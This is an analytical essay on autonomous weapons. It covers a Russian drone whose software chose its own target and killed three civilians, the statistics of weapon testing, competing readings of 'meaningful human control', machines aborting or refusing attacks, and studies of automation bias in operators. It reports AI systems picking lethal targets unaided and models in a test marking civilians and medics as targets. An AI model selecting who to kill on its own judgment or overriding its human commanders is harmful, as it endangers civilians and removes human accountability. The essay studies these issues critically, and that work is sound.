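An autonomous weapon can choose a target and still fail to reach it, as happened in the Zaporizhzhia attack of 6 July 2026. Russian operators sent about six drones, with no radio link and no designated target, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a *New York Times* investigation, says that one drone's software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. The drone hit a block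 of flats instead and exploded near people who had taken cover, killing three of them. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these were the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from this kind of experimental drone.

Better steering might have saved those three people. The attack would then have counted as a success in the records, regardless of whether the station had any military use or who was filling up a car beside the tanks. Software can learn to recognize propane tanks from pictures, but whether this tank was a lawful target that morning depended on facts that were not in the picture.

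### Recognising a target

Software that finds and classifies targets has improved too. CSIS says that in combat it now recognises them from about a kilometre away on average, up from 300 metres. One Ukrainian module can pick out infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. Telling a minivan from a tank is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the minivan is carrying ammunition or a family.

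There is less evidence on how the software performs when an enemy tries to deceive it. CSIS says the software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. But its study also lists inflatable tanks, false artillery, fog and dense cities among the conditions that confuse both algorithms and operators, and reports that precision falls outside controlled settings. The study gives no error rates for either claim, so it does not show whether a person or a program would more often mistake a decoy for a real gun.

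Unfamiliar environments cause similar problems. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, drones that used machine learning in mid-2025 still needed a person to identify the target or retrain the model for a new environment. More than a year later, an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* still expected drones to keep their human operators. He said an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could make a drone a danger to civilians or its own side. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reported on a test of 14 general-purpose AI models that the company Vals AI published in November 2026. When asked to pick out military targets, some of the models marked civilians and medical workers.

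Assessors have to agree on what an error is before they can count errors. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a story from Paul Scharre's time as a soldier in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The snipers didn't shoot her. A machine programmed to attack anyone the law allowed might have done so, since passing on a position can count as taking part in the fighting. An assessor who checked only legality might then mark the decision as correct, while most people would call it a terrible mistake. Two armies that define errors differently could therefore publish different error rates for the same weapon.

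### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose that the assessors do agree, and that a weapon passes every test. The number of tests determines how low we can conclude its failure rate is. If the failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask for 95% confidence, which here means ruling out any failure rate that would give the weapon less than a 5% chance of a clean record. The highest rate not ruled out is the solution to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*.

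| Trials, all without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows use the exact formula because the shortcut overstates the bound for small numbers of trials. If one trial fails, it takes about 475 trials instead of 300 to support a failure rate below 1%.

Real tests have been much smaller. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a comparison of guidance systems from seven companies in September 2026. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits, and six of the seven passed. A drone that hit only half the time would have had an even chance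 of passing. Since nearly all passed, most were probably better than that, but three attempts are too few to show how much better. As the ministry describes it, the test also had no decoys or civilian cars that the software could confuse with the target.

A small sample can be enough to show a difference in accuracy if the difference is large. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that the first ten test launches of a guidance module called TFL-1 all hit their designated targets. Ten hits cannot rule out a miss rate of one in four, but a pilot who hit half the time would manage ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. So if the tests were at all realistic, the module was more accurate than such a pilot.

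Rates of wrongful attacks are hard to compare because a decent army and a decent machine should both make them rarely. If soldiers at a checkpoint shot the wrong person in one encounter out of 200, a robot's makers would need about 600 encounters without a wrongful shooting to support a claim that it does better. They would also need to know the soldiers' rate, which they couldn't get from a survey or a set of incident files.

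An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If someone tries to surrender in one encounter out of 200, then 3,000 representative trials will include only about 15 surrenders. If the weapon handled every trial correctly, the test would show an overall failure rate below 0.1%, but 15 surrenders would be too few to rule out that it shoots nearly one surrendering soldier in five. Testers can fix this by staging hundreds of surrenders, but they would have to do the same for people carrying wounded friends, children holding toy guns and every other rare situation, and they will not think of them all.

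### When the enemy sets the test

Trials can predict how often a weapon will make mistakes in war only if they resemble the fighting to come. A drug company can test a pill on a few thousand patients and expect the next million to react in much the same way, because nobody is trying to make the pill fail. But an enemy will study the weapon, and once he learns what it mistakes for a tank, or what it fails to notice, he will produce more of it. The earlier trials will then no longer represent the battlefield.

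Engineers respond by retraining the software. CSIS says that recognition stays accurate only with frequent updates using fresh combat data. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies incoming drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. But the results of earlier trials may not hold for the updated software. An update that trains it to ignore a new decoy might also make it ignore a Red Cross flag. If earlier trials no longer counted after each update, an army that updated weekly would need 3,000 new trials a week to keep claiming an error rate below 0.1%.

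That is too strict, since testers can run the new version through all the old cases and concentrate on what has changed. They can also run 3,000 simulated trials in an afternoon. But the army then has to show that the simulation is realistic, and the enemy will look for whatever the simulation left out.

Shoker and Dorsey, who write mainly about software that proposes targets to people, argue that evaluators should examine a model together with its data, its operators, the chain of command and the pace of the operation. They say companies test their models in calm, fixed conditions, which reveal little about how the models would perform in a military headquarters under pressure. They mention an AI assistant that, according to the Pentagon, cut the time needed to check information about civilians by 97% in an exercise. No outsider has confirmed the figure, and it measures only the speed of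 the checks, not their quality.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reasonably object that no army has put a soldier through 3,000 checkpoint encounters before giving him a rifle, and that soldiers too will meet situations their training left out. This is a good reply to anyone who wants machines to meet a standard that people have never met. But it does not support a duty to use the machines. The argument for that duty claims that machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and nobody can show this without measuring both.

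Less proof is needed for weapons with narrow tasks. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* proposes that each weapon demonstrate, in realistic scenarios, only the abilities its job requires. Britain's Brimstone missile, which can search for vehicles by itself within a set area, would have to tell battle tanks from passenger cars. A robot sentry at a checkpoint would have to make subtler distinctions. The proposal borrows from the certification of aircraft controls. It is a sensible starting point, but weapons face enemies who change their tactics to defeat them, a problem that autopilots don't have with bad weather.

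### Same ridge, same information

Ramos, the Ranger platoon leader whose men fired at the wrong place in Afghanistan in 2009, had air support, good radios and an elite unit, which is more help than most soldiers get. A bullet hit one of the two wounded Rangers, and a ricochet hit the other and nearly blinded him. Would an autonomous weapon have made the same mistake?

Exhaustion after twenty hours of fighting and a climb to 10,000 feet may not explain the mistake. The radio intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion. A machine would not have been tired, but if it had received the same information and relied on it, it would probably have fired too.

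Software might even have been more confident than Ramos was that the figures were enemy fighters. As an invented example, suppose the chance that they were was 50% before any reports came in, and each of the three sources was right 80% of the time. If the sources were independent, three matching reports would raise that chance to more than 98%. But if the snipers and gunners expected to see the enemy because of the radio report, their own reports added little, and the true chance could be close to 80%. Software that counted the same evidence three times would still have put it above 98%. Ramos does not say whether his men influenced one another.

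Devitt discusses a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick that fits this problem. Under this test, a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it if it had been false. For the platoon, the test is whether the snipers would still have reported enemy movement if Americans had been moving there. A well-designed machine could be good at applying this test, because engineers can program it to check how far its sources depend on one another and to hold fire when they might share an error. But the contradiction-flagging AI that Ramos has in mind could have helped only if at least one source had disagreed.

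A machine with a live map of every Ranger's position would have had such a source, but so would Ramos if someone had given him the map. The improvement would have come from the map, whoever made the decision, so a fair test has to give the human and the machine the same information.

Devitt considers a drone that normally checks its own camera against a human operator and outside intelligence. If the enemy cuts its communications, the camera alone may not be enough to justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. This is a difficulty for the argument that autonomy is most valuable under jamming, because the drone over the patrol would have to decide about the man by the wall without being able to check its camera against those other sources.

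### What a commander can conclude today

Machines are better than most pilots at reaching a target that a person has chosen, especially when jamming or delay interferes. The evidence comes largely from people with an interest in the result, but the gap is wide and easy to explain. A commander who is going to attack an enemy truck anyway, and worries about where a drone might crash, already has some reason to choose a drone with autonomous guidance.

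She has no comparable figures for a weapon that picks its own targets. A machine may well make fewer mistakes than a crew at sea or high in the air, where there is less to confuse it. Nobody has yet shown that a machine is better than soldiers at telling a fighter from a civilian in a town, noticing a surrender or judging whether the harm to bystanders would be excessive. Armies already use AI tools to help choose targets, but even for these, Shoker and Dorsey describe the public evidence that they reduce civilian casualties as poor and contested. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that such tools can operate within the law, instead of waiting for others to find evidence of harm afterwards.

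This is why critics say that the duty-to-use position gives no guidance. A commander who must use the machine if it does better still has to guess whether it does. A defender could answer that commanders always act on incomplete evidence, and that 95% confidence is a convention for regulators, not a rule for someone whose patrol is under fire. On this view, the commander should use the drone if her honest estimate favours it over the mortar. That is fair when she has evidence for the estimate, such as months of watching this drone in this valley. A hit rate from the manufacturer is not enough, because it doesn't measure whether the drone would make fewer mistakes than the mortar there.

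Under this position, an army would need to find out how often the software and its own crews make mistakes. It could run the targeting software on drones that people still control, record what the software would have attacked, and have investigators check both the software's choices and the crews' against what they later learn on the ground. This would measure both error rates in the same fighting without giving the software control of a weapon. But it would be slow, and investigators often cannot reach the place or establish who the dead were. The army would also have to record how often its own crews are wrong.

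## What would it mean for a human to make every decision to kill?

A commander who doesn't know an autonomous weapon's error rates can avoid having to compare it with soldiers by leaving the decision to kill to a person. The human-decision position requires her to do this, and its supporters usually phrase the requirement as "meaningful human control". They disagree about what the person has to decide and how long before the strike the person can decide it.

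### From a minister's promise to a common phrase

The phrase comes from a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that weapon systems would "always be under human control". Yet in 2011 his ministry had said in a doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal provided that the system properly assessed the law of war.

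Article 36, a British campaign group, compared the two statements in *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). If both could be government policy, a promise of human control meant very little, so the group asked for *meaningful* control over each attack. At a minimum, it said, the planners of an attack must know enough about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, and an operator must start the attack by a positive action. The planners and the operator must also answer for the outcome.

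The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. In April 2016, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* reported emerging agreement among states that the concept should be central to their talks. In 2019 the members of the CCW endorsed the principle that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons. International consensus goes no further than that principle, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Some states reject even the phrase. Russia objected in 2024 that such terms had no general relation to law and only politicised the discussion, according to Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a US Army War College monograph.

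Human control has wide support, but there is little agreement on what it involves. Article 36 (2016) said that it had always meant the phrase "meaningful human control" to structure the debate, not to settle it. In its view, states need to define "meaningful", and they would need to do the same for "appropriate" or "sufficient".

### Why a person should decide

Supporters give three main reasons, and each calls for a different kind of decision.

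One argument is legal. Like Asaro, Article 36 argues that the law of war addresses people. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must choose a specific military objective, judge its value in the circumstances at the time, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. A machine that matches heat patterns to armoured vehicles, however well it works, is carrying out a process that a commander has taken into account in her own legal judgement, and is not applying these rules itself. Article 36 concludes that a machine must not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

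The second reason is accountability. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) quote an old IBM training manual's rule that a computer must never make a management decision, because nobody can hold it accountable. Accountability requires an identifiable person who knew what she was authorising, but she could authorise it some time before the attack.

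The third reason is moral judgement. Nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive, so people have to weigh each case. Article 36's 2013 paper adds that the law of war gets its force from people who could break the rules and repeatedly choose to follow them. If machines took over these choices, it argues, the law would no longer rest on anyone's moral decisions. This is the strongest of the three reasons for having a human decide close to the moment of attack, because nobody can weigh people's lives without knowing they are there.

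### One munition, two flights

Suppose an army has a loitering munition that, like the Harpy, searches for one type of military radar without anyone choosing a particular radar before launch. Each radar has a crew of three. On one mission, the munition searches empty desert for 30 minutes. On another, it circles a city for ten hours because the enemy has placed the same type of radar among houses there.

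On the strictest reading of human control, a person must approve each target. Article 36 describes this as legal decision-making and moral reasoning by human beings for every individual attack. The munition would have to report each radar it found and wait for an answer. An officer could answer quickly over the desert, where there is nothing to see but the radar and its crew, but over the city she would need to find out who was in the building underneath. Approval without that knowledge would not count, because Article 36 denies that a person is in control if she simply presses a button whenever a computer prompts her. If jamming cut the link, or the crew switched off the radar before she answered, there would be no attack. A munition that needs approval for every target is no longer an autonomous weapon, so this reading would in effect ban autonomous weapons from attacking anything with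 people in it.

A looser reading lets the munition attack unless a supervisor stops it. If the supervisor is distracted or the link fails, a weapon that needs her approval will not attack, but one that she can only veto will. She would have reason to use her veto rarely over the desert but often over the city, where she would have to notice which radar the munition had chosen, check its surroundings and act before the dive ended. A working paper for the treaty's group of experts (CCW GGE 2019) called supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon absolute minimum requirements but "no panacea". The evidence on how well people perform this task comes mostly from existing air defences and targeting software.

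For weapons it would not ban outright, the ICRC wants people to set limits before launch. Its *Autonomous weapons* recommends restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates, and keeping it away from civilians. The ICRC (2026) repeated these limits in its March call for a new treaty. The desert flight could meet them, but the city flight could not, because civilians live there.

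Limits on time and area matter because a commander's knowledge goes out of date after launch, and her intentions may also change. Suppose she has checked that there are no civilians near any of the radars, and that the chance of this ceasing to be true in each half hour is 2% in the desert and 10% in the city (the numbers are invented). After 30 minutes, the probability that her information still holds is 98% in the desert and 90% in the city. After ten hours, it is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% in the desert and 0.90²⁰ ≈ 12% in the city. So she could be better informed during a short flight over a city than at the end of a long one over the desert. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time mean less control, though a commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a small patch of land.

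American officials once worried about the same thing. Deveraux describes the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small weapon that searched for its own ground targets. The US military developed and tested it successfully but never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, attributed this to fear of unintended attacks, especially as the search area or mission length grew.

The ICRC combines its limits with supervision, so its version of the desert flight still needs a radio link. The Washington think tank CNAS (2016) asked only that people have enough information and time to judge that the attacks will be lawful, be able to decide when the weapon should stop, and make sure that a failure would not be catastrophic. It did not ask for real-time supervision, which many existing weapons, such as cruise missiles, also lack. A munition that destroyed itself after half an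 hour over the desert could probably satisfy CNAS without a radio link.

Even with fixed limits, nobody decides to kill the three people in the desert cabin. A defender of fixed limits can reply that the officer decided on one attack, against whatever radars were in that area during that half hour. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several targets, but warns that autonomy could stretch the idea of "an attack" until a single decision covers a whole operation. For example, if ten hours over a city counted as one attack, a single decision would cover everyone killed in that time.

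### Orders signed in advance

Some machines act too fast for a person to follow, and others do so little for so long that the person watching stops paying close attention. As a solution, Devitt (2023) proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* an "advance control directive", in which a commander sets out what a machine may do once nobody can intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where an advance care directive lets a patient state which treatments she would refuse if she later became unable to decide.

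Before writing a directive, the commander would work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones so that she could consider each choice at a human pace. The directive would describe the weapon, its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it could handle, and the missions it could carry out. It would also set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who was responsible for what, and which records the machine had to keep. The machine could not depart from these orders. The commander would answer for them, but only if her staff had given her all the relevant facts, because someone who signs with partial information has not really decided, just as a misinformed patient has not really consented.

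The directive for the desert flight could be short: attack this type of radar, inside this area, until half past two, then self-destruct. The directive for the city would have to cover a radar on a hospital roof, another beside a bus queue, a crew trying to surrender, and whatever else might happen in ten hours. Devitt bases the idea on medical care directives, but cautions that plenty of evidence shows they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because an illness changes in ways nobody planned for. She thinks machines may be easier to plan for than patients, since engineers can restrict what they do. She argues only that a justified use of these weapons ought to have a directive behind it, and does not endorse any particular use.

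Two differences weaken the comparison with medicine. A patient consents to what will happen to her own body, while the commander authorises the deaths of other people. A doctor or relative also reads the patient's directive at the bedside and can consider what she would have wanted in a situation she never imagined, but nobody does this when a munition carries out the commander's directive. An advance control directive is therefore a good way to record and check a decision about a simple mission, but for the city it would leave out the human judgement that makes care directives tolerable.

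### Is a human always in the loop?

If a signature before launch can count as control, it is not obvious why any weapon would lack it. Joseph Chapa, who was the US Air Force's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, illustrates the problem with an air-to-air missile called AMRAAM in Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024). A pilot finds an aircraft on her radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to where it expects the aircraft to be, turns on its own radar and works out how to hit it. The pilot is in "the loop" if it includes her decision to fire, but not if it means only this last stage.

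Chapa also thinks the phrase encourages planners to start with the machine's task and then look for a place for the person, when they should first decide what people must do and then ask where a machine could help. He points out that the Pentagon has never had a policy of always keeping a human in the loop, though officials often tell worried audiences that it does. The only such promise he found, in a 2022 policy review, concerned nuclear weapons.

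Deveraux goes further and argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design autonomous weapons, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He wants the Pentagon to redefine the loop as everything that goes into designing and using a weapon, so that no weapon could count as outside human control. He does not think this makes every use acceptable, and he proposes separate rules on training, authority, restrictions and accountability.

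Article 36 had answered this argument in 2013. It said that nobody imagines an autonomous weapon operating without some person setting its mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough. If every weapon is under human control by definition, a requirement of human control forbids nothing. It would allow both radar flights, and also a month-long flight over the city. Deveraux could still object to the month-long flight, since he suggests that commanders might restrict these weapons over dense urban areas. But his objection would depend only on that restriction, not on his claim about the loop.

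Chapa is right that people should say which loop they mean. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), asks whether the control is over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. But Chapa's missile example doesn't show that the choice is arbitrary, because the AMRAAM pilot picked out a particular aircraft and judged it hostile, and nobody has done that for any of the radars.

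Another loose reading defines control by its results. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, says that exercising control means taking whatever measures ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law, whether or not those measures include a human in or on the loop. On this reading, a munition that reliably avoided schools would be under human control for that reason. Supporters of the human-decision position would then have few grounds to object to the duty-to-use position, because both positions would depend on how well the machine performs.

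### Responding to reasons, and tracing back to a person

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define control without requiring someone to be present at the attack. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they adapted a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions and proposed two necessary conditions for control, which they called tracking and tracing.

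Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If either had been different in a way that mattered, the system would have behaved differently. One example of a failure is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

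Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must know, or be in a position to know, what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. They need not be in full control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving.

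The radar munition responds to a signal, while the officer sends it to destroy air defences without killing civilians unnecessarily. In the empty desert there are no civilians to hit, so the munition will do as she wants. In the city, a school beneath the radar would make her call off the attack, but the munition would dive anyway, so tracking fails. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, people can restore control by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. For instance, a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists could have its own lane. Choosing to use the munition in the desert restores control in the same way.

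Tracing can fail even when many people are involved. Suppose the programmers know that the munition does not avoid buildings, but assume that officers will allow for this. The officer accepts that she is responsible, but wrongly believes that it does avoid them. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, nobody has meaningful control. Merely requiring a human in the loop would not fix this, but better training for the officer could.

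Their account has limits, some of which they state themselves. People can disagree about whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system has to respond to them. Control also doesn't make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack because it will help her win meets both conditions and is guilty of the attack. More importantly for the human-decision position, the munition in the desert can meet both conditions without anyone deciding to kill that particular crew. The account explains well when a person is responsible for what a weapon does, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that every death needs its own decision.

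### May a machine refuse?

A machine could kill without a person's approval, but it could also abort an attack that a person has approved. Devitt, in her earlier work on what weapons can know, imagines a projectile heading for a building that is a lawful target when a child walks in. If the projectile turned away by itself, would it still be under human control? She compares it to an arrow with stabilisers that correct its flight. The archer no longer controls the arrow, but it still does what the archer intended.

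The officer who fired the projectile would presumably want it to turn away, so here the machine serves her intent. A personal essay on ICRAC's website accepts that even an imperfect ability to abort would be an improvement under the law of war over a missile with none, but notes that the machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill. That is true, so the wording of the principle matters. "Machines must not decide whether to kill" would forbid the missile from sparing the child, while "no machine may kill without a human decision" would not.

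An unlawful order is a harder case, because the machine would act against the commander's intent. Suppose she orders the munition to strike a hospital, and its software identifies the building and blocks the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to come from designers or lawmakers as well as from the person giving the order. On that view, the munition is still under human control, though not hers. Unlike a soldier who refuses such an order, a locked weapon does not choose to obey the law, but it keeps the patients just as safe.

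Refusing to fire can also be dangerous. If a ship's gun misidentified an incoming missile as an airliner and held its fire, the crew could die. An enemy could also exploit the lock. Devitt describes a false data feed that shows civilians in front of a military target so that a tank crew will not shoot, and the same trick might work on a machine. An army could let the officer override the refusal and keep a record of it. She would still make the decision, and investigators would know that the machine had warned her. Without an override, the machine would make the final decision, but only when that decision was to hold fire.

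The human-decision position is compatible with either arrangement, because it requires a person's approval for killing but doesn't require that approval to be sufficient. Under Devitt's own advance control directive, which is stricter, the machine could refuse only in circumstances that the commander had written down.

### Too strict or too loose

The readings differ most clearly when we add a weapon that few people object to, the automatic gun that protects a ship from missiles.

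| What counts as human control | Radar hunt, 30 minutes, desert | Radar hunt, ten hours, city | Ship's gun in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | Only if the munition asks first | Only if the munition asks first | Forbidden |
| A supervisor can stop each attack | Allowed while the link works | Allowed if she has time to react | Allowed if she has time to react |
| People fix limits beforehand | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
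| A commander signs detailed orders in advance | Allowed | Allowed if someone will sign | Allowed |
| A human is always in the loop | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The rule in the top row forbids a defence that many navies rely on, while the one in the bottom row permits everything. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* notes that requiring a human in the loop would be a very clear rule but would exclude many weapons already in use. Patriot air defences would pass if someone had to press a "Confirm" button before they fired, but Phalanx guns would be excluded.

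Supporters of the strict reading can make an exception for weapons that protect people from incoming missiles and shells. The essay on ICRAC's site argues that any credible treaty will need one. The essay proposes keeping these weapons switched off until there is warning of an attack, and having people supervise them continuously. The exception is easy to justify when the target is a missile, which carries nobody, but harder when it is a crewed aircraft.

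The exception also does not cover shells that American artillery fired during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Each shell released two submunitions. According to Deveraux, these scanned an area about 150 metres across as they came down and struck any vehicle they found, destroying nearly 50 in all. Gunners chose where to fire, but nobody approved each strike on a vehicle. Anyone who thinks that every tank crew is entitled to a separate decision has to condemn these shells.

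The solution is to require a human decision for each attack instead of each death, and to keep attacks small. This gives up the literal claim that a human makes every decision to kill, but keeps most of what the law and accountability require. Before launch, a commander can also ask whether she already knows enough to approve every strike the weapon might make. She could say yes for the shells, or for half an hour over empty desert, but not for ten hours over a city, even if she had signed off on the attack. States would still have to agree on how long an attack may last and how wide an area it may cover, and Article 36, which started the discussion, has never proposed a number.

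## Do people who supervise a weapon control what it does?

A person can approve every attack a weapon makes and still have no effect on whom it kills. The human-decision position assumes that this person would sometimes refuse, and in the right cases. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, might lead an officer to approve an attack on a bus that the software has mistaken for a troop carrier. She might also show the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. She could then attack the bus even though the software had correctly identified it.

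### Taking a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

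People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about the technology changed about 20% of their answers, those with moderate knowledge 25%, and those who knew most 16%. Having some knowledge seems to make people trust the AI most, though the differences are small. The rates include changes to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance on the AI, not mistakes.

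Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. The cadets also took more notice of whether the adviser, human or machine, had been extensively tested.

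That is encouraging for armies, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. The cadets had already done better in the practice rounds, and they took the test three years after the civilians. Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, and the cadets were no better than the civilians in this respect. Some participants may have trusted their own first answer.

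*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results from a simulated drone mission. The 135 participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot gave an opinion that, unknown to them, was random. When it disagreed with them, they changed their identification 58% of the time and their decision about firing a missile 62% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72% of trials, but after the robot disagreed, only 54% of their answers were right, little better than chance.

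The two tasks are too different to compare the rates directly, but it probably matters a great deal that the cadets had a guide to check, while Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory. The participants who deferred to the robot had also rated their confidence lower, at an average of 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who did not. A supervisor who has only the machine's output to go on is in much the same position as those who deferred.

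The study closest to real targeting, however, suggests that soldiers don't simply defer to AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a military targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The gap disappeared when participants were given more detail about the underlying information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limits, but complains that scholars keep repeating that soldiers will rubber-stamp AI targets without having tested the claim.

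He is right that the claim needs evidence, and his study is good evidence that soldiers do not defer to software just because it is software. But it does not show that they would catch the software's mistakes, because an officer can trust a program less than she trusts her colleagues and still approve most of the wrong targets it proposes.

Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Tiredness can also impair judgment. *Dissociable effects of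 fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that, in a simulated search for undersea threats, tired participants grew more confident in their false alarms.

The radiologists' early run of good advice matters because, according to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. So improving a weapon may make its supervisor worse at noticing the mistakes that remain.

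### How much does the operator add?

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to measure how much of the variation in what a system does comes from its operator rather than the machine. They use "responsibility" to mean this causal share, not blame.

Let *Y* be the machine's label for an object, "target" or "not a target", and let *X* be the operator's decision to attack or not. The operator's share is

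H(*X*|*Y*) ÷ H(*X*).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. H(*X*) is an observer's uncertainty about the operator's decision before seeing the machine's label, and H(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The operator's share is zero if the observer can always tell her decision from the label, and 100% if the label doesn't help predict it at all.

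Suppose that the machine labels half of all objects as targets, and that the operator agrees with it 98% of the time, whichever label it gives. She then attacks half of the objects, so H(*X*) is one bit. Someone who has seen the label is left wondering only whether this is one of the 2% of cases in which she disagrees:

H(*X*|*Y*) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14.

Her share is therefore about 14%. If she agreed 90% of the time, it would be 47%, and if she always agreed, it would be zero.

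She can still be useful with a low score. Over 1,000 decisions, she overrules the machine 20 times. If the machine is wrong in 50 cases and all her objections are in those cases, she prevents 20 mistakes. If she objects at random, she can expect to correct one mistake and make 19 new ones. Her score is the same either way, and an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. The model can therefore show when an operator adds almost nothing, but a high score does not establish that she improves the outcome.

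Douer and Meyer also calculated what an ideal operator would do if she had her own source of information and knew exactly how good the machine was. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at separating targets from everything else, her share drops below 20%. At three times, it is close to zero, because relying on a much better machine is the rational choice. Her share goes up again if she and the designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are. In one example, it rises from under 10% to between 40 and 50%. An operator who thinks killing a civilian is far worse than the designers did has a reason to overrule even a very accurate machine.

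An operator can also lose influence before she sees anything. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI can narrow a commander's options long before she knows that anyone has made a choice. If the software shows her 50 buildings out of 5,000 and she rejects ten, she may look independent, but she had no say over the 4,950 it left out, and a fair measure of her influence has to include them.

### Trusting the machine, and overruling it

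Both failings have contributed to deaths in air defence. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn blame the accidents partly on failures in the Patriot's automatic tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and planes. They describe a combination of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. Established practice made matters worse because it favoured the automatic settings.

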